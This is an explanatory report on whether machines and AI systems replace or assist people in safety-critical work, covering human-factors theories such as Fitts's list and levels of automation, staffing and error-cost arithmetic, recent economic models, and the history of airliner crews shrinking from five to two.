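# Do AI systems replace or assist people in safety-critical work?

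## What does it mean to replace or to assist a person in safety-critical work?

Safety-critical work is work in which an error can kill or injure people or, in finance, cause losses large enough to threaten a firm or a market. Examples include flying an airliner, directing air traffic, driving a train and reading a hospital scan. Engineers have been handing parts of such work to machines for about a century, and people usually describe the result as either substitution or augmentation. Substitution means that a machine does the work and the human role disappears, or fewer people hold it. Augmentation means that a machine does or supports part of the work while a person keeps the role and the responsibility.

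Arguments about whether machines have replaced or assisted people often confuse three claims. The first is that a machine can do a task, which a test can settle. The second is that the machine is allowed to do the task alone, which depends on a regulator, an employer or a legislature. The third is that fewer people have jobs afterwards, which only staffing figures can show. A machine can pass the test but never be allowed to work alone, and an industry can keep hiring after its machines are allowed to.

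### Tasks, roles and headcount

A task is one piece of work, such as reading a scan. A role is the set of tasks and responsibilities that one person holds, and headcount is the number of people in that role.

A machine can take over a task completely without replacing the person who used to do it, as an airliner's autopilot does when it holds altitude. The crew selects 35,000 feet on a panel and engages the autopilot. Sensors measure the outside air pressure, and a computer converts it into an altitude and compares that with the one the crew selected. If the aircraft has sunk 40 feet, the autopilot raises the nose slightly, then eases off as the aircraft returns to the selected altitude. It keeps doing this for hours. The pilots still choose the altitude, talk to controllers, watch the fuel and the weather, decide whether to divert, and are responsible for the flight.

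When a machine takes over a task, the people who did it can fare in four ways:

- The role disappears. Older airliners carried a flight engineer, and current ones do not.
- Fewer people hold the role, as when one operator watches five machines that five operators used to run.
- The role stays but its content changes. *Situational Awareness in the Commercial Aircraft Cockpit* describes this in airliners: automation did not eliminate the pilots' workload but moved it, from having too many things to do towards the disciplined oversight of functions that now run by themselves.
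- New roles appear to run the machine, such as technicians or remote operators.

These outcomes can occur together, which makes them harder to count. If a firm dismisses ten drivers and hires four remote operators, it has removed the drivers' role but employs only six fewer people.

The words used to describe today's AI products mostly suggest a changed role for the person. Communications of the ACM's *The Rise of the AI Co-Pilot*, an opinion article on generative AI, defends the word "co-pilot" on the ground that the person remains the pilot, who directs the system, makes the critical decisions and bears the final responsibility. It concedes that human oversight does not always improve the outcome, and that machines can be more accurate at some predictive and diagnostic tasks. Its case for keeping a person in charge therefore rests partly on accountability, which a more accurate machine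 would not provide. The article is also making a recommendation to designers, not predicting whether employers will keep a person in charge.

### Fitts's list

Research on dividing work between people and machines began with air traffic control. A group of ten psychologists led by Paul Fitts of Ohio State University wrote *Human Engineering for an Effective Air-Navigation and Traffic-Control System* (Fitts, Henneman and colleagues, 1951) for the Air Navigation Development Board, the US body then planning new equipment for the airways. The report compared the abilities of people with those of the machines of the day in eleven statements.

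| People did better at | Machines did better at |
|---|---|
| Detecting very faint light or sound | Responding fast, and applying great force smoothly and precisely |
| Perceiving patterns in light or sound | Repetitive, routine tasks |
| Improvising and using flexible procedures | Holding information briefly, then erasing it completely |
| Storing much information for a long time and recalling what is relevant | Deductive reasoning, including computation |
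| Inductive reasoning | Doing many different things at once |
| Exercising judgement | |

Some of the entries rested on measurements. In flight experiments cited by Fitts and colleagues, pilots sat blindfolded while the aircraft took up an unfamiliar attitude, then looked at their instruments and levelled it. They took an average of 1.55 seconds to move a control. An autopilot would respond much sooner. The psychologists admitted that other entries were little better than informed opinion, and warned that nobody could foresee what machines engineers would build later.

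The list became known as MABA-MABA, for "men are better at, machines are better at". *The ironies of human factors (2025)* describes automation, training and design as Fitts's three main remedies for unreliable human performance. Read literally, the list means that engineers should automate whatever the machine does better and leave the rest to the operator.

De Winter and Dodou (2011) collect critics' objections to the rule in *Why the Fitts list has persisted throughout the history of function allocation*. The list leaves out cost, motivation, fatigue and the organisation around the worker. It doesn't account for tasks that people and machines both do well, or for tasks that pass back and forth between them during a shift. Some of its claims about what people do better are also out of date. De Winter and Dodou noted that, by 2011, machine learning had given computers inductive reasoning,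 and machines could beat people at recognising faces under certain conditions. Fitts himself called the list "trivial and somewhat misleading" in 1962.

De Winter and Dodou nevertheless defend it as a rough scientific theory of what gets automated. They argue that machines take over routine, repetitive work first, while people still diagnose problems, plan and keep track of the wider situation. This fairly describes many cockpits and control rooms, but the theory is about tasks and doesn't predict the number of jobs. Fitts and colleagues left selection, training and the use of manpower out of their study, and named the number of people needed to operate and maintain a system as a further factor for planners to weigh. Even for a fully automatic system with no human operators, they expected human problems to remain in production and maintenance.

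### Levels and stages of automation

A comparison of abilities gives no measure of how much authority a machine has once it is at work. Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology supplied one while studying underwater vehicles and mechanical arms that people steer from a distance. Divers were reaching the limits of depth and safety, and fully autonomous robots were beyond the engineering of the time. The practical middle course was supervisory control, in which a person sets goals for an automated system, watches it and steps in when needed. Sheridan and Verplank (1978), in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, laid out ten ways of sharing a decision between a person and a computer. In paraphrase:

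1. The person does the whole job up to the point of handing it to the computer to carry out.
2. The computer helps by setting out the options.
3. The computer sets out the options and suggests one, which the person need not follow.
4. The computer selects an action, and the person may or may not take it.
5. The computer selects an action and carries it out if the person approves.
6. The computer selects an action and informs the person in time to stop it.
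7. The computer does the whole job and always reports what it did.
8. The computer does the whole job and reports only if the person asks.
9. The computer does the whole job and reports only if its own program calls for a report.
10. The computer determines whether to do the job at all, and whether to report it.

Levels 5 to 7 matter most for questions of permission. At level 5, the machine acts only after a person agrees. At level 7, it makes autonomous decisions, meaning decisions that take effect without a person reviewing that case first. Level 6 is harder to classify because the machine proceeds unless a person vetoes the decision, so if the warning is short or the operator is busy, the decision is effectively autonomous.

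A single scale also cannot properly describe a machine that gathers all the information for a job but decides nothing. In 2000 Raja Parasuraman, Sheridan and Christopher Wickens therefore split the work into four stages: acquiring information, analysing it, selecting a decision, and carrying out the action. Each stage can have its own level of automation. The table below gives approximate ratings at each stage for altitude hold and for a semi-automatic defibrillator, the device in public buildings that can restart a normal heartbeat with an electric shock.

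| Stage | Autopilot holding altitude | Semi-automatic defibrillator |
|---|---|---|
| Acquiring information | High: sensors measure air pressure continuously | High, once a rescuer has attached the pads that pick up the heart's electrical activity |
| Analysing it | High: a computer finds the gap between actual and selected altitude | High: a computer classifies the heart rhythm |
| Selecting a decision | Level 1 for the altitude, which the crew chooses; level 7 or above for each small correction | Level 5: the device selects a shock, and the rescuer must press a button |
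| Carrying out the action | High: the autopilot moves the control surfaces | Shared: the button press releases a shock of preset strength |

A fully automatic defibrillator differs from this one mainly in the last step. It announces the shock and then delivers it, which puts it at about level 6. The rescuer can veto the shock but no longer has to approve it, and must still attach the pads, keep bystanders clear and press on the patient's chest. The device has taken over reading the heart rhythm, which trained staff used to do, so a passer-by can now do the rest. Even with a high level of automation at three or four stages, there can therefore be as many people at the scene as before, though with different qualifications.

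Researchers disagree about how far to rely on the schemes. Sheridan remarked in 2000 that people had taken the ten descriptions more seriously than expected. In a reply to fellow researcher David Kaber, Jamieson and Skraaning agree with him that models built on human information processing may not describe how operators behave in complex systems, where teamwork and trust also affect the result. The levels and stages are useful for stating exactly what a machine may do, but less reliable for predicting how the people around it will perform.

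### The substitution myth

Lists and levels both make it easy to think of work as a fixed quantity, where each piece given to the machine is taken away from the person. Critics call this the substitution myth, the belief that a machine can take a person's place in a system while everything else stays the same. De Winter and Dodou trace the term to a 1997 work by Nadine Sarter and colleagues. Dekker and Woods (2002), in *MABA-MABA or Abracadabra*, argue that asking "who does what" fails because the real effects of automation are qualitative. Automation transforms what people do and forces them to adapt their skills and routines.

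Automation can take over one task and add another. In February 2007 the captain of a Boeing 757 reported an example to NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System (reprinted in Flight Safety Foundation, 2008). With the aircraft at 10,000 feet and cleared for the approach, the first officer selected 6,100 feet and a descent mode called flight level change. That mode did not protect against violating the altitude restrictions later in the approach, so the crew had to know this and check the restrictions some other way. A pilot who flies a descent by hand must also respect the restrictions, but has no modes to choose between.

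Two decades before the substitution debate, Bainbridge (1983) observed in *Ironies of Automation* that automation may expand rather than eliminate problems with the human operator. As a remedy, Christoffersen and Woods (2002) propose in *How to make automated systems team players* that systems be designed so people can see what the machine is doing and will do next, and can easily redirect it when they see a need to intervene.

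De Winter and Dodou think engineers should still ask who does what. They object that theories of human–machine partnership don't tell an engineer explicitly whether to automate a particular function, and that these theories are hard to prove wrong. They also think the criticism of Fitts is unfair, since the 1951 report had already warned that pilots who rely on an autopilot may lose manual skill and that people are poor monitors of machines. Both sides have a point, because an engineer has to assign each function to a person or a machine, and that assignment changes the remaining work.

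The “substitution myth” argument is weaker evidence about headcount than its name suggests. It shows that nobody can work out how many staff a new system needs by subtracting the automated tasks from the old job descriptions. *Detecting Occurrences of the “Substitution Myth”*, a systems engineering paper, explains that moving work to a machine creates the further work of making sure the machine functions properly. But this supervision may take far less time than the original task. If a machine saves a team forty hours a week and needs ten hours of supervision, the same output takes thirty fewer hours of work, and someone in another building may do the supervision. The argument rules out replacing a person with a machine without creating other work, but it leaves open whether the redesigned system employs more people, fewer, or none on site.

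### Fallback, safe states and equivalent safety

People often remain in automated work as a fallback, meaning they take over when the automation fails or meets a case it cannot handle. A second machine can also be the fallback. How capable the fallback must be depends largely on whether the system has a safe state, a condition in which it can stop without danger. A train is in a safe state when halted on its track, but an aircraft in flight has no safe state, so its fallback must be able to complete the flight. Hospital systems differ in the same way. Software that cannot interpret a scan can pass it to a doctor, which causes a delay, whereas a ventilator cannot simply stop.

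Regulators who consider removing or moving a person often apply a test called equivalent level of safety: the new arrangement must be at least as safe as the one it replaces. The comparison is between whole arrangements, fallback included, and a contest between machine and person at a single task cannot settle it. Some invented numbers show why. Suppose an automatic system fails once in 10,000 hours, and the person behind it fails to recover the situation once in every 1,000 such failures. Accidents of this kind then occur once in 10 million hours:

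1/10,000 × 1/1,000 = 1/10,000,000

If the person recovers only nine failures in ten, the accident rate is a hundred times higher, although the machine has not changed. The rate depends on how well the person performs when the machine fails, perhaps after hours of having nothing to do, and their ordinary proficiency is a poor guide to that. Fitts and colleagues wrote in 1951 that a controller cannot make intelligent decisions in an emergency without an adequate understanding of the traffic at that moment and for a short time before it.

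Finance is safety-critical only in a loose sense, because a faulty trading program or credit model does not injure anyone directly. The losses are financial, and a firm's capital can absorb them up to a point. An exchange can sometimes cancel mistaken trades. It can also halt trading, which comes close to a safe state, although investors remain exposed to price changes when the market reopens. Finance still resembles aviation and medicine in its stakes and speed, because an automated error can bring down a firm or disrupt a market before a supervisor has understood it.

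## When does automating a task reduce the number of people needed?

An employer's need for staff depends on how much work there is, how much human time each unit of it takes, and how many hours each person works:

staff = volume of work × human time per unit ÷ hours per worker

Automation directly changes only the human time each unit of work takes. For example, a hypothetical department that handles 12,000 cases a year at one hour each needs 8 people if each works 1,500 hours a year. If a machine cuts the human time per case by 40% while volume grows by 50% to 18,000 cases, the department needs 1.5 × 0.6 = 0.9 times as many people, or 7.2. Volume would have to grow by 67% (1 ÷ 0.6 ≈ 1.67) to keep all 8 people busy.

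The 10% fall in staffing may understate the machine's effect. If the extra cases would have come anyway, perhaps because the population was ageing, the department would have needed 12 people without the machine, so the machine does the work of nearly five. If the cases came only because the machine made the service cheaper, current staffing should be compared with the original 8. Staffing figures alone don't show why cases increased.

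The saving is also smaller when the automated task fills only part of the day, as reading scans does for radiologists. Suppose a machine saves 40% of the time on a task that takes up 36% of working hours. It saves 0.4 × 0.36 = 14.4% of the day, so at constant volume staffing falls to 85.6% of its old level. Growth in cases of about 17% is then enough to restore every job, provided the rest of the day's work grows at the same rate. If the other 64% is teaching and meetings that don't increase with the number of cases, the break-even growth is back at 67%.

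Human time per unit has to include checking the machine and handling the cases it passes back. A system that clears 70% of cases alone saves less than 70% of the work if it leaves the hard ones. If each remaining case takes one and a half times the old average, people still spend 0.3 × 1.5 = 45% of the original hours on them.

The formula fails where a rule fixes the number of people present. A control-room post that must be staffed day and night requires 8,760 hours of work a year, or five or six people at 1,600 hours each. If a machine removes 40% of the work, the operator has more idle time, but the employer still needs five or six people. Rules like this set much of the staffing in safety-critical work, including the two pilots of an airliner. Headcount can therefore stay flat for years while tasks disappear, then drop by a whole post when the rule changes.

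### Displacement, productivity and new tasks

*Automation and New Tasks* (Acemoglu and Restrepo, 2019) describes the same forces across a whole economy. The displacement effect is the loss of human work as machines take over tasks, which lowers the human time needed per unit of output. The productivity effect is the growth in the tasks people still do, which occurs because automation lowers costs and customers buy more. The reinstatement effect is the creation of new tasks in which people have an advantage over machines.

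The size of the productivity effect depends on the price elasticity of demand, which is roughly the percentage rise in volume for each 1% cut in price. Suppose staff time is the whole cost of a service, so that a 40% saving in time lowers the price by 40%. With a constant elasticity of 1, volume grows by 67% and staffing stays the same. With an elasticity of 0.5, volume grows by only 29% and staffing falls to 0.77 times its old level. With an elasticity of 1.5, volume more than doubles and staffing rises to 1.29 times its old level. Bank tellers are the usual example of higher volume outweighing the time saved, since US banks kept hiring them for years after installing cash machines.

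In much safety-critical work, staff are a small part of what the customer pays. If they account for 10% of the price, a 40% saving in their time lowers the price by 4%. Even if the price elasticity of demand is 1.5, volume then grows by only about 6%, and staffing falls to about 64% of its original level. Air traffic controllers are probably in a similar position, because few people would take an extra flight if air traffic control became cheaper. Growth in traffic can still protect their jobs, but it has to be caused by something other than the automation of their work. Employment falls further if a machine costs nearly as much as the people it replaces, because it displaces as many hours as a cheaper machine would but barely lowers the price.

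New tasks don't automatically appear in the numbers needed to offset displacement. Acemoglu and Restrepo use industry data to attribute the slower growth of employment over the preceding three decades to faster displacement (especially in manufacturing), weaker reinstatement and slower productivity growth. New work also tends to require new skills. In *What Makes New Work Different from More Work?*, Autor, Chin and colleagues (2026) find that new work counteracts displacement partly by creating new kinds of expertise that earn a premium. That helps to explain why total employment can hold up, but the workers whose tasks were automated may not be qualified for the new jobs.

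### Expert tasks and routine tasks

The number of tasks removed is only part of the story, because the remaining tasks determine who can do the job. Autor and Thompson (2025), in *Expertise*, compare two US occupations in which computers took over much of the routine work. Accounting clerks lost basic bookkeeping and kept the harder problem-solving. Inventory clerks lost some of their most expert work, such as computing prices, and kept counting, stocking and weighing. Between 1980 and 2018 the two groups moved in opposite directions:

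| Occupation | Employment, 1980 to 2018 | Average real hourly wage, 1980 to 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| Bookkeepers, accounting and auditing clerks | 1.62 million to 1.11 million | $13.07 to $18.17 |
| Stock and inventory clerks | 0.54 million to 1.48 million | $14.30 to $12.43 |

Autor and Thompson argue that the effect of automating a task depends on how much expertise it requires compared with the rest of the job. They assume that each worker in an occupation must be able to do all of its remaining human tasks, and that people with more expertise can do the work of those with less, but not the reverse. If a machine takes over the most expert task, more people qualify for the job, so employment rises and wages fall relative to other occupations. Automating the simpler tasks instead raises wages, because fewer people are qualified to do the work that remains. *Beyond Job Displacement* (Autor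 and Thompson, 2026) applies this to AI and argues that the same technology can make some elite occupations harder to enter while widening access elsewhere.

To test the idea, the study compared official US task descriptions for 303 occupations from 1977 and 2018. A text-matching program identified which tasks had disappeared and which were new. The study estimated the expertise each task required from its vocabulary, treating uncommon, field-specific words as a sign of specialised work. With the number of tasks held constant, a rise of a tenth of a standard deviation in required expertise predicted employment growth about 5% lower per decade. A 10% increase in the number of tasks predicted about 14% more employment. Removing tasks therefore tends to shrink an occupation, but removing its expert tasks can offset the loss by allowing more people to qualify for the work.

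The pattern is real, but the change in expertise by itself accounts for only about 2% of the variation in employment growth between occupations. The evidence also comes mostly from tasks that were removed, and the estimates for added tasks are imprecise. The model assumes that some simple human tasks always remain, so it doesn't fit telephone operators and three groups of machine operators at all, because their employment collapsed. It also assumes that the elasticity of demand is above the break-even value of 1. Autor and Thompson accept that employment of accounting clerks may instead have fallen because higher productivity satisfied the demand for their work.

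In safety-critical jobs, licensing and staffing rules can still limit employment after automation reduces the expertise required. Autor and Thompson (2024), in *Does automation replace experts or augment expertise?*, give median annual earnings of $36,370 for crossing guards and $137,380 for air traffic controllers, though both keep traffic from colliding. If a machine took over the hardest part of a controller's job, their model would predict an influx of less expert controllers. But a controller also needs a licence, and the number of posts depends on staffing rules as well as on how many people could do the work. A passer-by, by contrast, can use a public defibrillator without a licence.

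### The cost of an error

Saving staff time does not make a machine worth using if its mistakes cost more than the wages it saves. Let c be the cost of handling one case, p the probability of a serious error and L the loss when one occurs, with the subscripts m for the machine and h for the human. A machine working alone is cheaper than a person working alone when

c_m + p_m·L < c_h + p_h·L

Suppose a person costs $50 per case, a machine costs $2, and an error costs $1 million. The machine saves $48 per case, or $4.8 million per 100,000 cases, so 4.8 additional errors per 100,000 cases would cancel the saving. If an error cost only $10,000, it would take 480 additional errors to cancel it. This is one reason a company might automate its customer letters long before its medical decisions, even if the same software can draft both.

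High stakes can also favour the machine. If it makes fewer errors than a person, a larger L strengthens the case for it, and it may be worth using even if it costs more to run. But it is hard to prove that serious errors are rare enough. By a standard statistical rule, it takes about 62,500 cases without a serious error to show with 95% confidence that the rate is below 4.8 in 100,000.

The condition treats each loss as separate, which is more accurate for people than for programs. A faulty software update can cause the same mistake in every hospital that installs it, whereas a tired doctor may misread one scan. In finance, a thousand simultaneous losses may bankrupt a firm that could have absorbed them one at a time. L also depends on who calculates it, since an employer may include its own legal liability but not harm to others. A regulator that requires an equivalent level of safety won't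 accept more accidents in return for lower wage costs.

### When it is cheapest to keep both

Now suppose the machine handles each case and a person checks the result. The cost per case is c_m + c_r + p_b·L, where c_r is the cost of the review and p_b is the probability that an error remains after both have worked on the case. Keeping both is cheaper than using the machine alone when

c_r < (p_m − p_b)·L

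The review must cost less than the losses it prevents. Keeping both must also beat the person working alone, which requires

c_m + c_r − c_h < (p_h − p_b)·L

The table compares four arrangements, again with invented figures and a loss of $1 million per error. The assumptions are that reviewing a case takes as long as doing it from scratch, and that the reviewer catches 75% of the machine's errors in the cases they check. In the last row, the person checks only the 10% of cases that the machine flags as doubtful, which contain 80% of its errors.

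| Arrangement | Handling cost per case | Errors per 100,000 cases | Expected loss per case | Total per case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person alone | $50 | 10 | $100 | $150 |
| Machine alone | $2 | 20 | $200 | $202 |
| Machine, with every case checked | $52 | 5 | $50 | $102 |
| Machine, with a tenth of cases checked | $7 | 8 | $80 | $87 |

The machine in this example makes twice as many errors as the person, but the cheapest arrangement still uses it. Having a reviewer check every case is safest, and cheaper than using the person alone as long as the reviewer catches more than about half of the machine's errors. A reviewer who accepts all of the machine's answers adds $50 to the cost without preventing any errors.

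Checking only a tenth of the cases is cheaper still, and if the number of cases stays the same, it needs only a tenth of the original staff. An employer could accurately call this augmentation, because a person still makes the difficult decisions, but nine in ten jobs would be gone. Checking a tenth of the cases also leaves more errors than checking all of them, so a regulator and an employer might reasonably prefer different arrangements.

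Human review becomes less worthwhile as the machine improves. If the machine's error rate fell to 2 in 100,000 and each error cost $1 million, the expected loss would be $20 per case, so even a perfect reviewer costing $50 per case would not be worth paying for. If each error cost $10 million, the expected loss would be $200 per case, and the same reviewer would be worthwhile again.

### Two models from 2026

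Banerjee and Singh (2026), in *The Human-AI Substitution Principle*, build a similar cost comparison into a model of a firm with several layers of management. An AI system replaces a person when

C′ + λR′ < C + λR

Here C is cost, R is risk, λ is the weight the organisation gives to risk, and primed symbols refer to the AI system. If R is the expected loss and λ is 1, this condition is the same as the one above. Banerjee and Singh divide the AI system's risk into unreliability, regulatory exposure and damage to reputation. They also assume that the cost of extra capability in AI rises no faster than the cost of extra skill in people, which may not hold in every organisation.

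In Banerjee and Singh's basic model, a firm gives the whole task to whichever worker or system is cheaper after adjusting for risk. It splits the work only if the two are tied, if different tasks have different costs, or if a constraint requires a split. When AI is cheaper and a rule demands a minimum share of human work, the firm keeps exactly that minimum. Small improvements in the AI don't change the allocation until AI becomes cheaper, and then the firm switches at once. Banerjee and Singh therefore predict sudden jumps in adoption when a regulator clears a product.

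The all-or-nothing result arises because the model divides a task into shares and gives each share the cost of whoever does it, with no benefit from one worker checking another. Cross-checking made the combined arrangements cheapest in the table above, and it is a central reason for keeping two parties in safety-critical work. Banerjee and Singh list the lack of interaction between people and AI as one of the model's limitations.

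They illustrate the model with an imaginary professional services firm of 341 people, basing some values on earlier research. An analyst costs $101,500 a year after adjusting for risk, against about $41,000 for the AI system, so in the model it is cheaper to replace every analyst. This remains true when they raise the regulatory risk to represent healthcare or defence. An analyst of baseline skill would become cheaper only if the AI system's risk were about three times what they first assumed. The result therefore depends heavily on a risk figure they chose for illustration. They derive the model's predictions mathematically and suggest ways to test them, but do not test them on employment data.

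Gao and Huang (2026), in *Bounded by Risk, Not Capability*, instead score how automatable existing occupations are. They break 923 US occupations into 2,087 work activities, such as examining a crime scene for evidence. Four open-weight language models rated how feasible each activity was for AI, from 0 to 3, and how serious a failure would be, from 1 to 5. A formula combines the two ratings into an automation score between 0 and 1. An activity whose failure could kill someone scores zero however capable the AI is, and one with a severe legal or safety risk can score at most 0.3. Each task gets the lowest score among its activities, and each occupation gets the average of its tasks' scores, weighted by importance.

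Only 41 occupations, or 4.4%, score 0.6 or higher. Data scientists score highest, at 0.71, while oral surgeons score zero. Gao and Huang asked 31 experts to check a sample of 100 activities. The experts' ratings closely matched the language models' ratings on feasibility, but less closely on risk. On the most disputed activities, experts from management, law and related fields rated the risk higher. The four language models date from 2024 and are much weaker than the leading systems of late 2026, so the feasibility ratings may already be too low.

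Gao and Huang's formula gives dangerous work low scores by assumption, not because of evidence about employers. They partly acknowledge this, describing the cut-offs as rules of thumb and warning against reading the scores as forecasts of job losses. The ranking of occupations barely changes when they assume more or less tolerance of risk, but both alternatives they describe keep the rule that potentially fatal activities score zero. They do not compare the scores with actual changes in employment. Applied to older technology, the same rule would give zero to holding an airliner's altitude, which autopilots do routinely.

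The formula also penalises an AI system for the harm it might cause without subtracting the harm that people already cause in the same job, so a machine that made half as many fatal mistakes as a surgeon would still score zero.

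## How did airliner crews shrink from five people to two?

In the 1950s a long-haul airliner usually carried two pilots, a flight engineer, a navigator and a radio operator. Airliners designed since the 1980s need only two pilots. This is the clearest historical case of technology replacing people in safety-critical work, with the pilots taking on the tasks that the new equipment couldn't do. Technology made each cut possible, but regulators and unions strongly influenced when it happened.

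### The radio operator

Over the oceans, crews exchanged messages with the ground in Morse code, which required a trained operator. Kahn's *History of Trans-Oceanic Navigation and Communication at Seaboard* describes the work at one American airline. The operator let out a weighted wire antenna about 50 feet long, sent and received the messages, and reeled the wire in before landing. Frow, a former pilot for the British airline BOAC, recalls in the memoir *Flight deck changes over 50 years* that the operator also collected weather reports for the captain.

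Long-range voice radio ended the radio operator's job. On US domestic routes, voice had mostly replaced Morse before the war, and Radio Age (1941), a trade magazine, described the weight saved as "160 pounds of radio operator". On ocean routes the change came in the early 1950s, and Seaboard Airlines' *Radio Operators were employed 1947* dates the end of the role there to 1954. Pilots then made the radio calls themselves. At first they had to install a separate crystal for each frequency, but by 1960 they could select any of 28,000 frequencies from a control panel in Seaboard's newest aircraft.

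Voice radio removed the need for Morse code, the scarce skill in the radio operator's job. Someone still had to talk to the ground, but more people could now do it, as Autor and Thompson's model predicts. The pilots were already on board, so the airline no longer needed a separate radio operator.

### The navigator

The navigator worked out the aircraft's position when the crew had no landmark or nearby radio beacon to use. At night this meant measuring the height of stars with a sextant through an opening in the cockpit roof. According to Frow, a fix from three stars took more than ten minutes of calculation, then three sightings of exactly two minutes each, two minutes apart. By the time the navigator had plotted the position, it was 15 minutes old, and an aircraft flying at 300 knots had travelled another 75 nautical miles. The navigator then passed the pilots a note with a new heading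 and the point beyond which they would not have enough fuel to turn back.

Airlines tried several replacements in the 1960s. One was Doppler radar, which bounces beams off the surface below and uses the change in their frequency to measure the aircraft's speed and sideways drift. Pan Am Historical Foundation's *Pan Am Decides to Install Inertial Navigation Capability on Its Jet Fleet* recounts that the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US regulator, approved Doppler for the airline in 1961, provided it trained its pilots and changed its procedures. Seaboard also tested a Doppler system but rejected it. The radar could fail over smooth water, and the equipment overheated.

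Inertial navigation worked better because it needed no signal from outside the aircraft. Gyroscopes and accelerometers measure changes in the aircraft's motion, and a computer adds these up to track its position from a known starting point. The units on Pan Am's 747s were accurate to a few tenths of a mile over several thousand miles. By the end of 1970, Seaboard had fitted two inertial systems to each aircraft and no longer used navigators. The pilots entered the starting position and the route, then checked the aircraft's progress. Some airlines had dropped navigators years earlier, and a few kept them until about 1980.

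The FAA could also withdraw permission to fly without a navigator. A former Pan Am pilot told Jetwhine (2024), an aviation blog, that the airline was dismissing its professional navigators in 1968. The next year the FAA again required a navigator on some Pacific routes, and on any flight where one of the two Doppler units had failed. Pan Am gave the work to pilots, sending its 200 most junior ones to navigation school.

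### The flight engineer

The flight engineer began as a travelling mechanic. Pan Am put mechanics on its Latin American flights in 1933 because many airfields there had nobody to repair an aircraft. As airliners grew, the job moved to a panel in the cockpit, where the engineer monitored and adjusted the engines, fuel, electrical power, hydraulics and cabin pressure. The engineer sat behind the pilots and could also watch what they did. Frow recalls several occasions when an engineer's intervention "saved the day".

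Pilots wanted a flight engineer's help. FAA World (1981), the regulator's staff magazine, published a history of the dispute by the agency's historian, Nick Komons. It reports that the pre-war DC-3 had 188 items that needed the pilots' attention, and the larger DC-6 had 445. The Lockheed Constellation had 629, but the engineer looked after 395 of them. After a series of crashes in 1947, the Civil Aeronautics Board, which then made the safety rules, required a flight engineer on four-engine airliners weighing more than 80,000 pounds at take-off.

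Komons calls the weight limit arbitrary. Workload depends on cockpit design, and the 73,000-pound DC-4, which was involved in most of the crashes, was exempt. None of the crashes had happened because the plane lacked a flight engineer. The rule required an engineer on the DC-6, although its cockpit had no engineer's panel. American Airlines objected that the extra person would have nothing to do, and the board replied that an engineer in the spare seat could still keep a lookout.

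The board also let airlines choose between mechanics and pilots for the job, which set two unions against each other. Jets made the dispute worse because a Boeing 707 could do the work of five DC-6s with no more pilots than a single DC-6, and the Air Line Pilots Association (ALPA) feared for its members' jobs. ALPA insisted that only qualified pilots should occupy the working seats in a jet. American had already promised the third seat to its mechanic-trained engineers, so to avoid a strike it added a fourth crew member, who received full pay but had no meaningful duties. By the mid-1960s, after years of strikes and a presidential commission, ALPA controlled the third seat at all but four US airlines. Many mechanic-trained engineers had therefore lost their claim to the job well before automation eliminated it.

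Manufacturers then designed airliners that two pilots could fly without a flight engineer. In 1965 the FAA replaced the weight limit with an assessment of workload and certified the twin-engine DC-9 for two pilots. Douglas, the manufacturer, had put all the flight controls within reach of either pilot and simplified the aircraft's systems. In the larger airliners of the 1980s, computers monitored and adjusted the systems and displayed faults on a screen. If something failed, one pilot flew while the other worked through the checklist, which the engineer used to help with.

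### The dispute over the DC-9-80

For a time, the number of people in a cockpit depended on the airline's labour contract. The FAA certified the Boeing 737 for two pilots in 1967, but arbitrators set United Airlines' crew at three in 1970. The next year, another arbitrator allowed Aloha Airlines to fly the plane with two because the airline operated in light traffic and fair weather. Pilots at Wien, an Alaskan airline, went on strike in 1977 over the loss of the third crew position. A presidential board settled the strike two years later by setting the crew at two.

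In August 1980 the FAA certified the DC-9-80, a larger version of the DC-9, for a crew of two. The pilots' union, ALPA, objected strongly. President Ronald Reagan appointed a task force in March 1981, after an agreement with the union that averted a walkout, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *For the record (4)*. Its members were John McLucas, a former head of the FAA, Fred Drinkwater of NASA and Lieutenant General Howard Leaf of the US Air Force. They had 120 days to review the FAA's decision and advise on the Boeing 757 and 767, which were still in development. They visited manufacturers, rode in cockpits and held ten days of public hearings.

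*Report of the President's Task Force on Aircraft Crew Complement* (McLucas, Drinkwater and Leaf, 1981) set out the arguments of both sides. ALPA and the flight engineers' union argued that a third crew member added a margin of safety when workload peaked, automation failed or a pilot fell ill, and could also look out for other aircraft in crowded skies. They did not generally claim that two-person crews were unsafe, and ALPA conceded that the third member might one day become unnecessary if conditions improved.

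The manufacturers and airlines, joined by many pilots, replied that automation left a third person with too little to do, and that a bored colleague could distract the other two. They argued that the view from the third seat was poor, and that cutting unnecessary radio calls and cabin duties would deal with distractions better than adding someone to share them. They also cited the safety record for 1980, when two-crew aircraft made up about 24% of the scheduled US airline fleet and flew 42% of its passenger departures, and the certified airlines had no fatal accident in more than four million passenger flights.

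Both sides had money at stake, but McLucas and colleagues accepted that both were genuinely concerned about safety. They noticed that pilots tended to trust the crew size they were used to. They unanimously concluded that two people could fly the DC-9-80 safely and that a third "would not be justified in the interest of safety". They reached the same conclusion about the 757, the 767 and the Airbus A310 as designed, subject to certification tests that had not yet taken place.

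### What the accident rates could show

McLucas and colleagues compiled their own data on 230 accidents involving scheduled US passenger jets from 1971 to 1980. The 74 accidents labeled crew-related in the table are those in which official investigators had named a pilot or flight engineer as a cause or factor.

| | Two-person crews | Three-person crews |
|---|---|---|
| All accidents per million departures | 2.86 | 6.28 |
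| Crew-related accidents per million departures | 1.46 | 1.73 |
| All accidents per million flight hours | 3.09 | 3.47 |
| Crew-related accidents per million flight hours | 1.58 | 0.96 |

Only the difference in the first row was statistically significant, and most of it came from turbulence injuries on 747s, which reveal little about whether the cockpit needs an engineer.

Whether two-person or three-person crews look safer depends on how crew-related accidents are counted. Two-person crews had slightly fewer per departure but about 65% more per hour of flying. The rates imply that their flights averaged a little under an hour, against about 1.8 hours for three-person crews, so they took off and landed more often per hour. Departures are the fairer measure because most accidents happen near airports.

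The numbers are also small. The published totals and rates imply about 23 crew-related accidents with two-person crews and 51 with three. With so few accidents, a standard 95% confidence interval for the two-crew rate per departure runs from about half to 1.4 times the three-crew rate. An earlier FAA study had found a significantly lower rate for two-person crews than for three-person crews, but when McLucas and colleagues reapplied its rules for excluding irrelevant accidents, they removed another 50 and the two-crew rate came out slightly higher. None of the investigators' files addressed whether crew size had contributed.

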